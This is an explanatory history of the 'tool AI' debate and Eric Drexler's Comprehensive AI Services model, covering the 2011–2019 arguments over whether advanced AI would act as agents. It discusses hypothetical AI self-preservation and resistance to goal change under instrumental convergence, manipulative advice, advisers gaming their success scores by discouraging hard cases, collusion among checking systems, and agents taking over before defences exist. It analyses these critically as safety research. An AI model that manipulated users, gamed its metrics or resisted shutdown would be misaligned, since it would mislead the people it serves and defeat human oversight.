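# Drexler's Comprehensive AI Services and the tool AI argument

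## The tool AI argument and its critics, 2011–2016

Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS) is a model of how AI could become superhuman at every task without anyone building a single superhuman mind. The engineer Eric Drexler set it out in the 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*, which describes general intelligence as a growing collection of services, each doing a task for a client. Drexler was taking up a question from 2011, when Holden Karnofsky asked why very advanced AI should act in the world at all if it could work out what to do and leave people to do it.

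### The agent that worried people

Karnofsky co-directed GiveWell, an organisation that recommends charities to donors. People kept asking GiveWell about the Singularity Institute (later renamed MIRI), a small nonprofit concerned with the dangers of superhuman AI. The institute worried about *agents*, which are systems that choose and carry out actions in pursuit of a goal. A trading program is an agent if it places its own orders, but not if it just emails its owner a list of promising stocks.

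The usual way to write down an agent's goal is as a *utility function*, a rule that gives each possible outcome a number. An ideally rational agent picks the action $a$ with the highest expected utility, $EU(a) = \sum_o \Pr(o \mid a)\,U(o)$, the sum of each outcome's number weighted by its probability. Suppose $U$ counts paperclips. Given a choice between 1,000 paperclips for certain and an even chance of 3,000 or none, the agent takes the gamble, because it yields 1,500 paperclips on average. Other effects on the world make no difference to the sum unless they change the number of paperclips.

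Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argued that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, so a highly intelligent machine might care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. He also argued for *instrumental convergence*, the thesis that very different final goals favour the same subgoals. The sand-counting machine can't count while it is switched off, so it has a reason to keep itself running even if it places no value on its own survival. It also has reasons to stop anyone from changing its goal and to gather resources, and none of these reasons depends on malice.

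Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012) summarised the institute's case roughly as follows. An artificial general intelligence (AGI), far more capable than people in every relevant way, might arrive within 20 to 100 years. It would probably maximise some utility function, and nobody could stop it. The things people value are a tiny subset of what a machine could pursue, so somebody had to work out a "Friendly" utility function before the AGI arrived.

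Karnofsky thought this remedy was itself extraordinarily dangerous. He put the chance of catastrophe above 90%, even if a hundred of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the Friendly AI design. He reasoned that complex plans usually fail without feedback, and that this design would get its first real test only when the AI was launched.

### Calculate, then report

His alternative first appears in Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), the record of a phone call and six weeks of emails with Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who took the institute's side. The 2012 essay reduced it to a pair of procedures. The tool works like this:

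1. From a fixed body of data D, calculate which action A would score highest on some measure P.
2. Show the user A, the likely steps along the way, and other actions that also score well.

The agent differs only at the end:

1. From D, calculate which action A would score highest on P.
2. Do A.

Karnofsky's usual example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores candidate routes on factors such as distance and traffic and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can add a constraint and ask again, or ignore the suggestion. The program isn't rewarded when the driver complies, so it has no incentive to mislead. Karnofsky also sent Tallinn a code sketch of the general version. It loops through every possible action, predicts each outcome, scores the outcome with a utility function built from the user's request, and reports the highest-scoring action.

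Although a tool AI sounds like an *oracle*, an AI that only answers questions, Karnofsky insisted that the two were different. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) analysed ways of controlling an oracle and found considerable difficulties even with so narrow a design. The oracles Karnofsky had read about were agents with their own utility functions, which had to be either kept confined or designed to want to help. He argued that a tool would have no wants. It might misread a question and rank the wrong option first, but it would have no motive to deceive.

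He also held that tools should be the default picture of advanced AI. He wrote that practically all software to date could run as a tool, and usually did. He also thought, though not with high confidence, that intelligence involves considering and scoring actions before carrying any out. If programmers can separate those steps in the code, they can leave out the instruction to execute.

Karnofsky anticipated three objections. He disputed the claim that self-improving AI must end up as an agent, arguing that a tool could go through a set number of rounds of improvement and come out as a better tool. He said that a tool that needed more data could explain what it needed and why, and wait. He thought people who would build agents to win a race for power were unlikely to stop to apply a theory of Friendliness either, so security measures would have to deal with them.

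Karnofsky told Tallinn that a general tool would still be enormously dangerous, because it would help its user get whatever the user wanted, including superweapons. In this scenario, the danger comes from the user's goals rather than the machine's.

Tallinn's best point was that a tool is only a small step from an agent. A short "master" program that repeatedly queries the tool for the best next action, and then takes it, would turn the tool into an agent. He imagined a loop that queries the tool for which data packets to send over the internet to minimise the oxygen in the atmosphere. Karnofsky granted that such a loop would probably be easy to add, but argued that people wouldn't want to add it. Hooking Google Maps up to your car, he wrote, was neither easy nor tempting to a reasonable person. This defence makes the tool's safety depend on human restraint rather than on the tool itself.

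Tallinn also distrusted the prediction function, which he called "a rug" with all the potential problems underneath. A function that forecasts the world better than any human team is already most of a superintelligence, and assuming it has no side effects ignores the hard part of the problem. He also expected competition to cause trouble, because if several groups had such systems, each would lose ground to its rivals whenever its machine waited for a human. He put the chance that the first AGI would be a tool, have no side effects, and never be used to make another kind of AGI at less than 10%, and probably less than 1%.

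Karnofsky thought it even more likely that specialised AIs would transform the world before any general system arrived. He thought a "philosopher AI", superhuman at philosophy and useless at everything else, could quickly make the institute's theory obsolete. This guess is the closest idea in Karnofsky and Tallinn to Drexler's services.

### Advice that nobody can check

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's best-known researcher, replied to the essay in 2012. He allowed that a planner that only reports might turn out to be the right design, but objected that nobody had said what program the English phrase "just make suggestions" stood for.

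Karnofsky's search loop runs through every possible action, which no computer can do for an open-ended problem. Practical route planners use shortcuts and often return a good route rather than the best one. A general planner would have to do the same, so its output would depend partly on the user's request and partly on which plans its search could find easily.

Karnofsky had suggested that the prediction function could be the human brain's own method run on faster hardware. Yudkowsky replied with the example of Rubik's Cube. It took some thirty years of mathematics and programming to produce a program that could solve any position in at most 20 moves. The brain's native planning doesn't find those solutions at any speed, so people had to invent a different algorithm. A planner that outdoes humanity would therefore need to do original research and write its own programs, which makes the comparison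 with a map less convincing.

The problem gets worse at the reporting step. The chess computer Deep Blue could recommend a pawn move, but the full reason for it was a tree of billions of move sequences. A superhuman planner might output a DNA sequence and predict that the resulting protein would cure cancer, when its users couldn't even confirm for themselves how the protein would fold. After a dozen such answers, people would accept its plans without checking them, so their power to veto would no longer filter out bad ones.

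Requiring plans that people can understand is an obvious fix, but the program would then select its words for their effect on a reader, and someone would have to specify which effect. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a commenter in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program replies that death is near and unavoidable, and the patient despairs and commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost. If the program scores answers by the accuracy of the user's beliefs, an answer like that can pass. If it scores only how good the result is, a useful falsehood can score higher than the truth, and if it scores the user's happiness, recommending drugs can score well.

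Stuart Armstrong (2012), in *Tools versus agents*, reached a similar conclusion by considering how an efficient plan would be written. A catastrophic plan for ending human suffering would be a list of steps, such as funding a certain lab and emailing a certain politician, without the label "kill everyone". The reader would depend on the summary to know where the steps led, so the criteria for a good summary have to serve the same purpose as a Friendly utility function in an agent. Armstrong also argued that plans people come to dislike are inefficient, because people can stop them halfway, so the top-ranked plans will tend to be ones that nobody wants to stop until it is too late.

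Whether that follows depends on what P measures, as readers argued in the comments under Armstrong's post. If the program scores each plan as though somebody carried it out, the wording of the report doesn't affect the score, and the report is just a readout. If the score includes how people will respond to the report, manipulative wording can raise it. Karnofsky clearly had the readout in mind. But the person reading the report often has to carry out the plan, and a planner that ignores how that person will react will give bad advice about anything involving people, so his defence works better for designing bridges than for politics.

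Yudkowsky also disputed the "default picture". Computers reallocate memory and cars apply stability control without a user's approval, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. Advisory software seems typical because it is the software people see. This objection seriously weakens Karnofsky's generalisation about software, although each of these systems has a narrow task and none resembles the institute's all-purpose maximiser.

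### Why people would choose agents anyway

If software already acts on its own wherever asking a person is impractical, it matters how often asking will be impractical. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen (2016) expected the pressure towards agents to be nearly universal, for two separate reasons.

The economic reason starts from Amdahl's law, a rule about bottlenecks in computer engineering. If a person accounts for a share $h$ of the time a process takes, even an infinitely fast machine can speed up the whole process by a factor of at most $1/h$. A trading firm whose human overseer causes half the delay can at most double its speed by using faster machines. As the machines improve, the person accounts for a larger share of the remaining time, so the gain from removing the person grows.

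People can also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where humans team up with computers, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the machine to catch blunders. Later the humans mostly picked among moves that the machines suggested. By about 2007, games were increasingly decided by human errors, including misclicks, and the human's job had shrunk to preparing openings. Chess favors this argument because a game gives a quick and undisputed result. Gwern accepted that regulation and the fear of rare disasters could slow the change elsewhere, but he expected the pressure to persist because people who use Google Maps want to be at their destination, and directions are a substitute for that.

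Gwern put more weight on the second reason, that choosing actions makes a system better at learning and computing. Suppose a program must find the dose at which a drug turns toxic, on a scale from 0 to 1, to within a margin $\varepsilon$. If it receives test results for random doses, it needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ of them. If it chooses each dose itself, it can test the midpoint, discard half the range and repeat, which takes about $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ tests. For a margin of one thousandth, it would need about ten tests instead of roughly a thousand. Gwern cites such gaps from research on active learning, in which a program picks its own training examples.

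The same pattern appears at other levels. Neural networks do better when they can choose which parts of an input to focus on and how long to keep computing. A robot arm learning from random movements may never produce a successful grip, so it has to make its best attempt, learn from the failure and try again. The Go program AlphaGo reached professional strength by learning from records of human games, and became superhuman by playing against itself. Much of this is *reinforcement learning*, training by trial and reward. Karnofsky's tool takes its data set D as fixed, which Gwern thinks would hold it back.

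There is also a short proof that the best agent should never be worse than the best tool, since an agent can always choose to only communicate, which makes it a tool. The proof assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.

These examples bear on different claims. A network that chooses where to look in a photograph takes no action in the world and can still finish by printing a label. Even AlphaGo's self-play happened inside a computer. Such cases undermine Karnofsky's sharp distinction between calculating and acting, because the calculation itself involves many decisions, but they don't show that a system must send emails or move money to be intelligent. The robot arm is better evidence for that, as is any problem where the learner needs feedback from the world.

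By 2016 Karnofsky, who had gone on to lead the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, had changed his view considerably. In *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, he said that reinforcement learning might make an effective agent much easier to build than an effective tool. Deep learning also seemed to make it extremely hard to see how a system reaches its answers, and he had counted on being able to see this. He still saw some potential in tools, but thought there was a greater risk that the approach would prove infeasible.

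Two questions remained open. The first was whether people could safely rely on advice they can't check from a system far more capable than they are. The second was whether they would settle for advice when a system that acts is faster and perhaps smarter. Answering the first would not settle the second, because even perfectly honest advice offers no protection once the system's owner has used Tallinn's loop to turn it into an agent.

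## Drexler's report: general intelligence as a collection of services, 2016–2019

Drexler (2019) described a growing gap between theories of advanced AI and actual AI research in *Reframing Superintelligence*. In his view, the theories equated advanced AI with powerful agents, while researchers were producing an expanding set of capabilities in which agency was optional. He wrote the text as a series of Google Docs that he shared between December 2016 and November 2018, largely in response to discussions among AI safety researchers. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, the research centre that Bostrom directed, published the collection in January 2019.

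The report's forty sections overlap a lot, but its core argument is short. Drexler (2019) set it out as a chain of questions in *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, the slides for a workshop in Puerto Rico that January. AI systems come from research and development. They perform tasks, and in time they will be able to perform whatever tasks humans can. Research and development is itself a set of tasks, so AI will take those over too, including the task of building new AI. Drexler called the model "mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive", meaning that he was forecasting where AI would go and also advising people to keep it on that path, though a reader could accept the advice and still doubt the forecast.

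### Automating AI research

The argument about research has three steps:

1. By hypothesis, advances in AI will let people automate and speed up all human tasks, bit by bit.
2. The parts of AI research that nobody has automated yet are human tasks.
3. So advances in AI will let people automate and speed up all of AI research.

The argument depends on its first step, which anyone worried about superhuman AI has probably already granted. Its conclusion is also fairly modest, because it leaves open how fast the automation will come and whether one enormous agent will do all the work. Drexler therefore needs a separate argument to exclude such an agent.

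The mathematician I. J. Good had suggested in the 1960s that a machine better than people at designing machines could set off an "intelligence explosion". Later writers usually pictured one system repeatedly rewriting itself. Drexler calls this kind of system an *AGI agent*, meaning a single, general-purpose, self-improving AI that pursues goals in the world.

Drexler thought that such an agent had no natural role in the process. AI research consists of loosely connected jobs, such as inventing training algorithms, writing benchmarks and designing chips, and none of them requires competence at everything. By 2017 researchers had already used reinforcement learning to find better network architectures and training algorithms, although people still had to define what the programs searched through. If a search program finds a better architecture, engineers can use it in the next search program,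 which may find a better one still. This is *recursive technology improvement*, in which AI technology contributes to its own progress without any program modifying itself.

Drexler argued that a single self-improving agent wouldn't be simpler than a collection of services, because drawing a boundary around a system doesn't simplify its contents. The agent would need all the same research skills, and its builders would also have to integrate them tightly and make the whole autonomous. Before becoming superintelligent, a system would have to become good at AI development, and its developers could use that skill in an ordinary laboratory. I think this shows that an intelligence explosion doesn't need an AGI agent. Whether people would build one anyway depends on how much they lose by keeping the parts separate.

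Gwern had argued that any person inside a fast process becomes its bottleneck. Drexler answered that people can stay outside the inner loop of basic research, in which tools improve other tools, and still set its objectives, judge its results and watch for danger. He argued that this would not cause delays because a new training algorithm has no effect on the world until somebody builds an application with it. He did not specify what the monitors should look for or how they should intervene. This is a large gap, because a faster loop also gives them less time to notice that something has gone wrong.

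### How a collection becomes general

An *AI service* is a task that an AI system performs for a client, which may be a person or another program. A collection of such services isn't yet general intelligence, because a new problem may fall outside all of them. Drexler therefore added the service of developing new services. People count as generally intelligent because they can learn to do things they can't do yet. Learning changes the person who learns, but a software system can add a new ability by building another system, without changing itself.

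Suppose a hospital wants its discharge notes in Tigrinya and no existing service can translate them. One service interprets the request and asks who will read the notes. Others propose a design, train the translator and look for its mistakes. After release, another collects complaints and prepares an upgrade. Together, these services produce a new translator without learning Tigrinya themselves. The example is invented, but the jobs in it are all on Drexler's list of development tasks.

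Development services also build other development services, much as factories make machine tools for other factories. Drexler called this regress "loopy, not infinite". A collection of services that can extend itself in this way to any task is *Comprehensive AI Services*, or CAIS. "Comprehensive" corresponds to the "general" in AGI.

This makes CAIS general by definition, so it would be a mistake to object that an AGI agent could do something CAIS couldn't. Critics have to argue instead that nobody could build CAIS or that it would work badly, and coordination is the obvious difficulty to raise. Some part of the collection has to split an unfamiliar problem into pieces and assign them, and the better it gets at this, the more it resembles a general planner. Drexler counted coordination as one more service, but classifying it that way doesn't show that coordination is easy.

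### Broad knowledge, one task

Translation was Drexler's main example of a service that could become superintelligent without becoming dangerous. Translating jokes, chemistry textbooks and cricket reports well requires knowing far more than grammar, so developers have a strong incentive to give a translator ever more knowledge of the world. But it still only takes in a text and returns a text, which is a *bounded task*, limited in scope and duration.

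Google's systems had already moved some way in this direction. In 2016 its researchers trained one network to handle 12 language pairs, using no more parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) than they had used for a single pair. They found that the network encoded sentences with the same meaning in similar ways, whatever the language. Drexler took this as a sign that the network represented meaning in a form largely independent of any one language. The added knowledge had broadened the range of translation the network could do, but translation was still its only task.

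The training examples, the scoring method and the limits on computing power defined the task implicitly, so nobody had to formally define good translation either. If most useful work is like translation, people can get superhuman help without first specifying the Singularity Institute's "Friendly" utility function.

Translation is a favourable case, though, because the jobs are short and separate, and bilingual readers can check the results. Drexler expected the pattern to extend to work as broad as engineering a city's transport system, but he called the full range of such tasks an open question. He also warned that the same broad understanding would bring enormous risks if autonomous corporations used it to maximise profit without limit.

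### Why bounded tasks should be safer

Drexler used Bostrom's orthogonality thesis to limit his instrumental convergence thesis. If any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal, a highly intelligent system can have the goal of translating one sentence. Once the sentence is translated, the system gains nothing by staying switched on or acquiring more computers. Seeking power would waste time and make the system worse at its job.

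A task can have a narrow subject and still be unbounded. Drexler recalled a conversation around 1990 in which the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky pointed out that the goal of playing the best possible game of chess could justify turning all accessible resources into chess-playing machinery. Producing the best possible translation of a page is unbounded in the same way, whereas translating the page on a particular server within a second is bounded because the task limits the effort as well as the result.

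The argument relies on dividing big projects that take years into bounded tasks, such as training a system, testing it, supplying it with resources and upgrading it. Drexler accepted that the collection of services would still drift towards the usual subgoals, because people keep software that works, competition produces better technology, and successful services attract resources. He called these tendencies *tropisms*, the biological term for growth such as a plant's towards light, and compared them to the behaviour of an economy, which expands without having a will. The comparison is apt but only partly reassuring, because economies still do a lot of harm.

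The task that developers set also doesn't fully determine the system that training produces. A network trained to translate might pick up other abilities or tendencies. Drexler expected strong optimization to remove these. Engineers who optimize a machine for one job strip out whatever the job doesn't need, which is why a race car can't carry a load of passengers.

A simple formula, which isn't Drexler's, shows how this would work. Suppose developers score each candidate translator by $S = Q - \lambda C$, where $Q$ is the quality of its translations, $C$ is the computing power it uses, and $\lambda$ is the weight given to computing power. A part that makes long-term plans raises $C$ and adds nothing to $Q$, so the harder the developers optimize, the more likely they are to remove it. Drexler wrote that components optimized in this way would have "no spare time to daydream about world domination".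 He also noted that developers can use the weight on computing costs to shape the system, so they can set $\lambda$ above the real price of computing.

But the formula only penalises what uses resources without helping with the task. A detailed model of human motives helps with translating novels, so the system would keep it, even though it would be just as useful for manipulating people. The pressure also makes a system safer only if $Q$ measures something bounded. Drexler described a system with full access to the internet and the objective of maximising the flow of money into certain accounts. It could bet on a fall in share prices and then crash a power grid. Better optimisation would make that system more dangerous, so the safety of services depends heavily on people choosing bounded objectives.

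### Advice that doesn't have to persuade

Giving advice is also a bounded task, but critics of Karnofsky's tool AI had shown that it could become manipulative. Drexler attributed this problem to optimizing advice for the results it produces. Advice produces results only if someone follows it, so this objective rewards persuasion. He proposed optimizing advice for the results it would produce *if followed*.

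An example with invented numbers shows the difference. A plan is worth 100 to a client who follows it and nothing to one who doesn't. Clients accept an honest description of the plan 50% of the time and a manipulative one 90% of the time. The chance of acceptance is $p$, and the value of the plan once accepted is $v$.

| How developers score the advice | Honest | Manipulative |
|---|---:|---:|
| Value if followed, $v$ | 100 | 100 |
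| Expected result, $p \times v$ | 50 | 90 |

The manipulative version has a large advantage under scoring by expected result but none under scoring by value if followed, which does not depend on $p$. Readers of Armstrong's 2012 post had made much the same point, and Drexler did not claim it was new.

The details of the scoring matter a great deal, however. The easy way to measure value if followed is to wait, see which clients took the advice, and average their results. Suppose half the clients have easy problems, where the best plan is worth 100, and half have hard ones, where it is worth 20. If half of each group accepts, the average among those who accept is 60. Now suppose the adviser makes its plans for hard problems sound so unappealing that only 10% of those clients accept. The average becomes

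$$\frac{0.5 \times 100 + 0.1 \times 20}{0.5 + 0.1} \approx 87.$$

The adviser's score has risen from 60 to about 87, although none of its plans has improved. Its clients are worse off, because the average benefit across everyone who asked has fallen from 30 to 26. These numbers are also illustrative and don't come from Drexler. Surgery has a known version of this problem, since surgeons can improve their success rates by turning away the sickest patients.

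Developers can avoid this by scoring every plan as though the client had followed it, including the plans that clients refused. The average is then 60 however many clients accept. But nobody sees what would have happened to the clients who refused, so developers need a model to predict it. This raises Tallinn's worry about the prediction function again, because any error in the model becomes an error in what the adviser learns to recommend.

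Wording can also affect how well people carry out a plan. A patient who believes that a treatment is certain to work may skip fewer doses than one who hears the honest odds, so the treatment's value if followed is higher when the patient hears the exaggeration. Drexler's objective removes the reward for winning consent, but it still rewards exaggeration that makes people follow the plan more closely, unless the scoring also holds the client's later behaviour fixed.

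Drexler also suggested that an adviser could offer several options with their costs, benefits and risks, and leave the choice to the client, and that separate systems could criticise each proposal. He argued that critics with different training and information, and no memory of earlier cases, would find it hard to collude with the proposer, and that a single dissenting critic could expose a deception. The use of separate critics is the most direct answer in CAIS to Yudkowsky's worry about advice that nobody can check. It still requires a critic who can spot the flaw and a client who can tell a sound criticism from a false alarm.

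Competition could undo much of this. Drexler warned that if developers succeed by attracting users, the most appealing advice will win even when it is harmful, just as false news stories often attract attention. The market would then create pressure to manipulate users, even if no single adviser's training rewarded manipulation.

### Services compared with tools

Karnofsky and Drexler both treated agency as optional, but they differed over where safety should come from. Karnofsky left every action to a person, while Drexler's AI services could act without asking. A self-driving car, for example, has to brake before its passenger could approve the decision. Drexler expected AI to take over such decisions wherever speed matters, as in missile defence and financial trading. People could still choose the strategy, because an AI able to make excellent strategic decisions could suggest excellent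 options to them instead.

CAIS lets machines act where waiting for a person would be a serious disadvantage, which avoids much of the pressure that Gwern thought would push people from tools to agents. It also gives up Karnofsky's main safeguard. Drexler relied instead on bounded tasks and separate components that developers can test, replace and set to check one another.

A service may itself be an agent. In Drexler's model, AI development produces agents among other things, but doesn't depend on them. Even Tallinn's loop, which automatically carries out a tool's suggestions, is acceptable in CAIS if its task is bounded. Booking a train ticket is bounded because the loop stops once it has the ticket, while a loop that keeps trying to minimise the oxygen in the atmosphere has no such stopping point.

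The evidence shows that CAIS resembles the tool AI argument, but not that it descends from it. Drexler's reference list includes Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* but nothing by Karnofsky. In the acknowledgements, Drexler thanks Tallinn, Bostrom, Yudkowsky and dozens of others, but not Karnofsky. These omissions don't rule out influence, because Drexler apologised in the preface for making little effort to credit ideas.

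Drexler also did not think that services would eliminate agents. In 2019 he wrote that there was "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe AGI agents, and that people would probably build AGI agents unless someone actively prevented it. He hoped that by then the world would have superhuman security services to contain them. In *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler (2023) described his services model as an addition to work on dangerous agents, and he took the importance of that work for granted.

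## The 2019 debate: would agents emerge anyway?

Drexler's report drew detailed replies within the month. Rohin Shah (2019), an AI safety researcher, posted a summary that set off a long discussion, and another researcher, Richard Ngo, published *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). Both had talked the ideas over with Drexler. They expected highly capable services to arrive before any superhuman general agent, but doubted that services would stay ahead.

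Critics made three claims that are easy to confuse: people might build agents on purpose, one general system might outperform many services, and a collection of services might come to behave like an agent. One of these can be true without the others. For example, a single large system could be the world's best translator without being an agent, and someone could build an agent out of curiosity even if it did every job worse than existing services.

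### Who would want an AGI agent?

Drexler argued that people value AI for what it does, such as driving a car or designing a spacecraft. He reasoned that no single job needs every ability, so customers gain nothing when a supplier combines them all in one agent. He expected curiosity and the old dream of a humanlike machine to keep attracting some researchers to agents. But he thought military and economic competition were stronger influences, and that competitors would pay for results regardless of how they were produced.

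A customer might still prefer one assistant to a catalogue of services. Drexler replied that a coordinating service could provide a single interface to the rest, so users needn't notice that the services are separate. He added that it would be harder to give an AGI agent the right goals, because they would have to motivate every useful task and no harmful ones, while a translation service's goals only have to cover translation.

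Ngo thought researchers would favour agents anyway, because people naturally think in terms of individuals with goals. This reason is fairly weak, and weaker than his argument about company bosses. Researchers have built plenty of successful AI, including translation software, without thinking of the program as an individual.

Drexler had argued that leaders would hand fast tactical decisions to machines and keep the strategic ones. American nuclear strategy took decades to plan, yet it allows for an immediate counterstrike, so people can deliberate slowly over a plan that machines carry out quickly. In an emergency, a leader could choose by instinct from a set of excellent options. Giving up the choice altogether would bring increasing risks and diminishing benefits.

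Ngo asked what happens when a chief executive can't improve on one AI's strategic advice or on another AI's execution of it. The company would then have no reason to keep the chief executive, and it would have an incentive to merge its narrow AIs into one more efficient system that decides and acts, perhaps with the goal of maximising shareholder value. Ngo reported that Drexler agreed this was dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats.

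Drexler's argument explains why chief executives would want to keep their jobs, but boards and shareholders decide whether they keep them. Drexler made an exception for leaders who lose the trust of more powerful people, and that exception covers chief executives whose board trusts the software more than it trusts them.

### Time to prepare

Drexler had conceded that somebody would probably build an AGI agent anyway unless others prevented it, since services that can build any AI system also make agents easier to build. The defences therefore had to be ready before anyone built one.

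To design defences, Drexler proposed simulated contests between teams of attackers and defenders, both with superhuman help. Where it was uncertain what was physically possible, the simulations would favour the attackers, but the defenders would have far more resources. The winning defences would be deployed early, alongside surveillance good enough to put an upper limit on what any untrustworthy group could physically do. An agent that appeared in such a world could be superhumanly intelligent and still be outmatched. Drexler called this stage "unopposed preparation".

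Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI risk, asked in a comment on Shah's post where the unopposed period would come from. The report argues that superhuman services can come before AGI agents. Dai objected that if somebody could combine services into an agent, or use them to design one, agents would arrive at nearly the same time as the services. And if an early agent could take over the world before the defences were ready, some people would have a compelling reason to hurry.

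Shah suggested that Drexler would deny the danger, because an agent wouldn't be much more capable than the services everybody else had. Dai pointed out that in that case ordinary policing would be enough, and Drexler wouldn't have needed to describe special defences against AGI at such length. Dai guessed that the delay was based on the report's remark that AGI, unlike CAIS, requires conceptual breakthroughs.

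That remark had some support in 2019. Shah noted that existing techniques produced systems that optimised over a limited period, and that there was no clear way to get very long-term planning out of them. Dai replied that nobody knew how to do many of the other things CAIS requires either, and asked why this breakthrough should come last. Shah shared Drexler's intuition that long-term planning was harder in some deeper way, though he couldn't really say why. He agreed that the point was crucial and that the report's arguments weren't strong enough to persuade everyone.

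Dai also worried about the order in which services would arrive. A service that predicts how disruptive a new technology will be, for example, would have few past cases to learn from, and the situations that matter most would be unlike any of them. A general-purpose reasoner might be able to make such predictions, but by the time one existed, AI would already have produced many risky technologies. Safety services may therefore depend on many simpler services, which people could already be misusing. Shah agreed with this too.

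This is a serious problem for Drexler, whose defences depend on events happening in a particular order that he gives little reason to expect. Peter McCluskey, a more sympathetic commenter, thought the plan assumed that fairly responsible organisations would develop CAIS well before anyone else had equally powerful AI. He found this assumption plausible but called it one of the weakest parts of the analysis.

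Ngo was more pessimistic about global coordination. He thought people were generally bad at it and shouldn't rely on it to keep anyone from building an unbounded agent. He thought such an agent, once built, would eventually overtake the services because it would have a more efficient internal structure and work harder at improving itself.

Ngo concluded, with less confidence, that technical researchers should concentrate on agents even if services come first. He argued that a large risk is usually easier to reduce than a small one. In his illustration, cutting a 50% risk by a tenth removes 5 percentage points, while cutting a 5% risk by nine tenths removes only 4.5. This comparison treats the two risks as separate, but in Drexler's scheme they are connected. Services would supply the defences against agents, so research that makes services reliable could reduce both risks.

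### One system or many

Much of the debate was about how much better an agent would be than a service. In his *Book Review* (2019), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander imagined a paperclip maximiser built with the technology of the time. It would study records of how people had obtained paperclips, then output plans for a person to review, and that person would make paperclips 10% more effectively. Bostrom's imagined agent would do vastly better, so Alexander expected pressure to build it eventually, and he couldn't see why Drexler disagreed. Drexler disagreed because he thought services could match anything an agent could do.

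Shah didn't believe this, because deep learning researchers had repeatedly found that *end-to-end training*, which trains one system on a whole task, works better than joining separately built parts. They had found this in computer vision and language processing, and by 2019 the same thing seemed to be happening in robotics.

Spoken translation shows why training a single system can help. If one service transcribes speech and another translates the transcript, the second can't distinguish a sarcastic "wonderful" from a sincere one, because the transcript leaves out the tone of voice. A network trained to translate speech directly into speech can keep any features of the voice that matter, including ones its designers never thought of. Shah expected collections of services to come first, because they need less computing power, but he expected a single system to outperform them later at most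 tasks.

Drexler accepted that end-to-end training was powerful but doubted that it would work for everything. He questioned what it would mean to train one system end to end on driving, witty conversation and AI research, since these tasks have different inputs, outputs and measures of success. At the time, researchers were struggling to transfer learning even between similar video games.

He also argued that separate parts can learn things a single task won't teach. A system that learns only from driving may respond badly when a child chases a ball into the road, because this rarely happens. A separate model of human behaviour could learn from playgrounds, where children chase balls all the time, and then help the car.

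Drexler drew the same conclusion from human organisations. A chemical company employs chemists, engineers and accountants, who can train in parallel because most of what each needs to know has little to do with the others' work. The managers who coordinate them need only a fraction of that knowledge. Drexler saw a similar division of labour in a 2017 translation network, in which one component sent fragments of each sentence to a few of the thousands of small "expert" networks. The experts started with the same design and specialised by themselves during training.

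That last example is good evidence that specialisation is efficient, but the specialists emerged inside one network and divided the work in peculiar ways that no engineer had chosen. Ngo objected to requiring that people specify, or even understand, each module's job, because he thought systems free to find their own divisions would outcompete those that weren't. He had no objection to a general AI made of modules. If any useful piece of computation counts as a service, so does each lobe of the human brain, and being made of services in that sense doesn't make a system safe.

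Ngo gave writing his own essay as an example of a task that doesn't divide well. He had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind. The impression came from conversations, reading and general knowledge, and it changed as he wrote. It is hard to see how an idea-understanding service would pass that impression to an essay-writing service. Ngo also noted that people use mostly the same faculties for very different tasks. If many services need the same faculties, merging them may be more efficient, particularly if the merged system can learn a new task quickly without retraining.

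Drexler's best answer on speed is pooled learning. A thousand self-driving cars can gather a given amount of experience in a thousandth of the time one car would need. The developer can train on all of it centrally, test the new version and send it to every car. This works very well for learning about unusual road hazards, but less well when the relevant experience belongs to one client and the job is due the same day, as with Ngo's essay.

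Learning on the job also weakens one of Drexler's safety arguments. He had stressed that developers can separate learning from performance, so that a trained system carries out its task without changing. Shah replied that people worry about systems that keep learning or planning while in use. Even a system with fixed parameters might do so if it has an external memory and has learned a planning procedure. If people buy a general system because it adapts quickly, they will be reluctant to turn that adaptation off.

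Even so, the winning system need not be an agent with long-term goals. After exchanging emails with Drexler, Shah separated the question of whether future systems would be modular and transparent or integrated and opaque from the question of whether integrated ones would pursue long-term goals. He and Drexler clearly disagreed about modularity, but they may have been closer on goals, because Shah thought it reasonable to predict that even opaque systems would specialise in bounded tasks. He still worried about "inner optimizers", trained systems that themselves search for ways to achieve some objective, which may not be the one their developers intended.

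Ngo had reason to expect long-term goals because the only general intelligence we know of consists of individuals who pursue open-ended goals. Evolution produced them through something like the semi-random, computation-heavy search that drives much AI progress, and many researchers hoped to repeat the process by training agents in simulated worlds. Alexander added that agents might be easier to "evolve" this way than services, in which case they could appear early, without their designers recognising them as agents.

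Drexler granted that humanlike learning might be essential for a general ability to learn. But he thought an AI could practise an enormous range of humanlike tasks without acquiring anything like life goals, because developers select software for how well it serves some purpose, whereas evolution selected organisms that stayed alive and reproduced. His argument holds as long as the training tasks are bounded. A simulated world that rewards programs for surviving and gathering resources would bring back the selection pressure that Drexler says engineering can avoid.

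### When services act together

The remaining possibility is that each service is harmless but the whole collection behaves like an agent. Drexler complained that people discussing AI safety widely assumed any group of rational AIs would behave this way. The assumption is based on a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which shows that anyone whose choices meet certain consistency conditions acts as if maximising the expected value of some utility function. Even if each service meets those conditions, the group may not.

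A small example, not from Drexler, shows why. Two services choose how to ship a parcel. One minimises delivery time, the other minimises cost, and they change the current plan only if both approve.

| Plan | Hours | Cost |
|---|---:|---:|
| Slow train | 30 | $30 |
| Express train | 28 | $25 |
| Plane | 10 | $50 |

If the current plan is the slow train, the pair will switch to the express, which is both faster and cheaper, and will never switch back. But it won't switch between the plane and either train, because the cost service blocks any move to the plane and the speed service blocks any move away from it.

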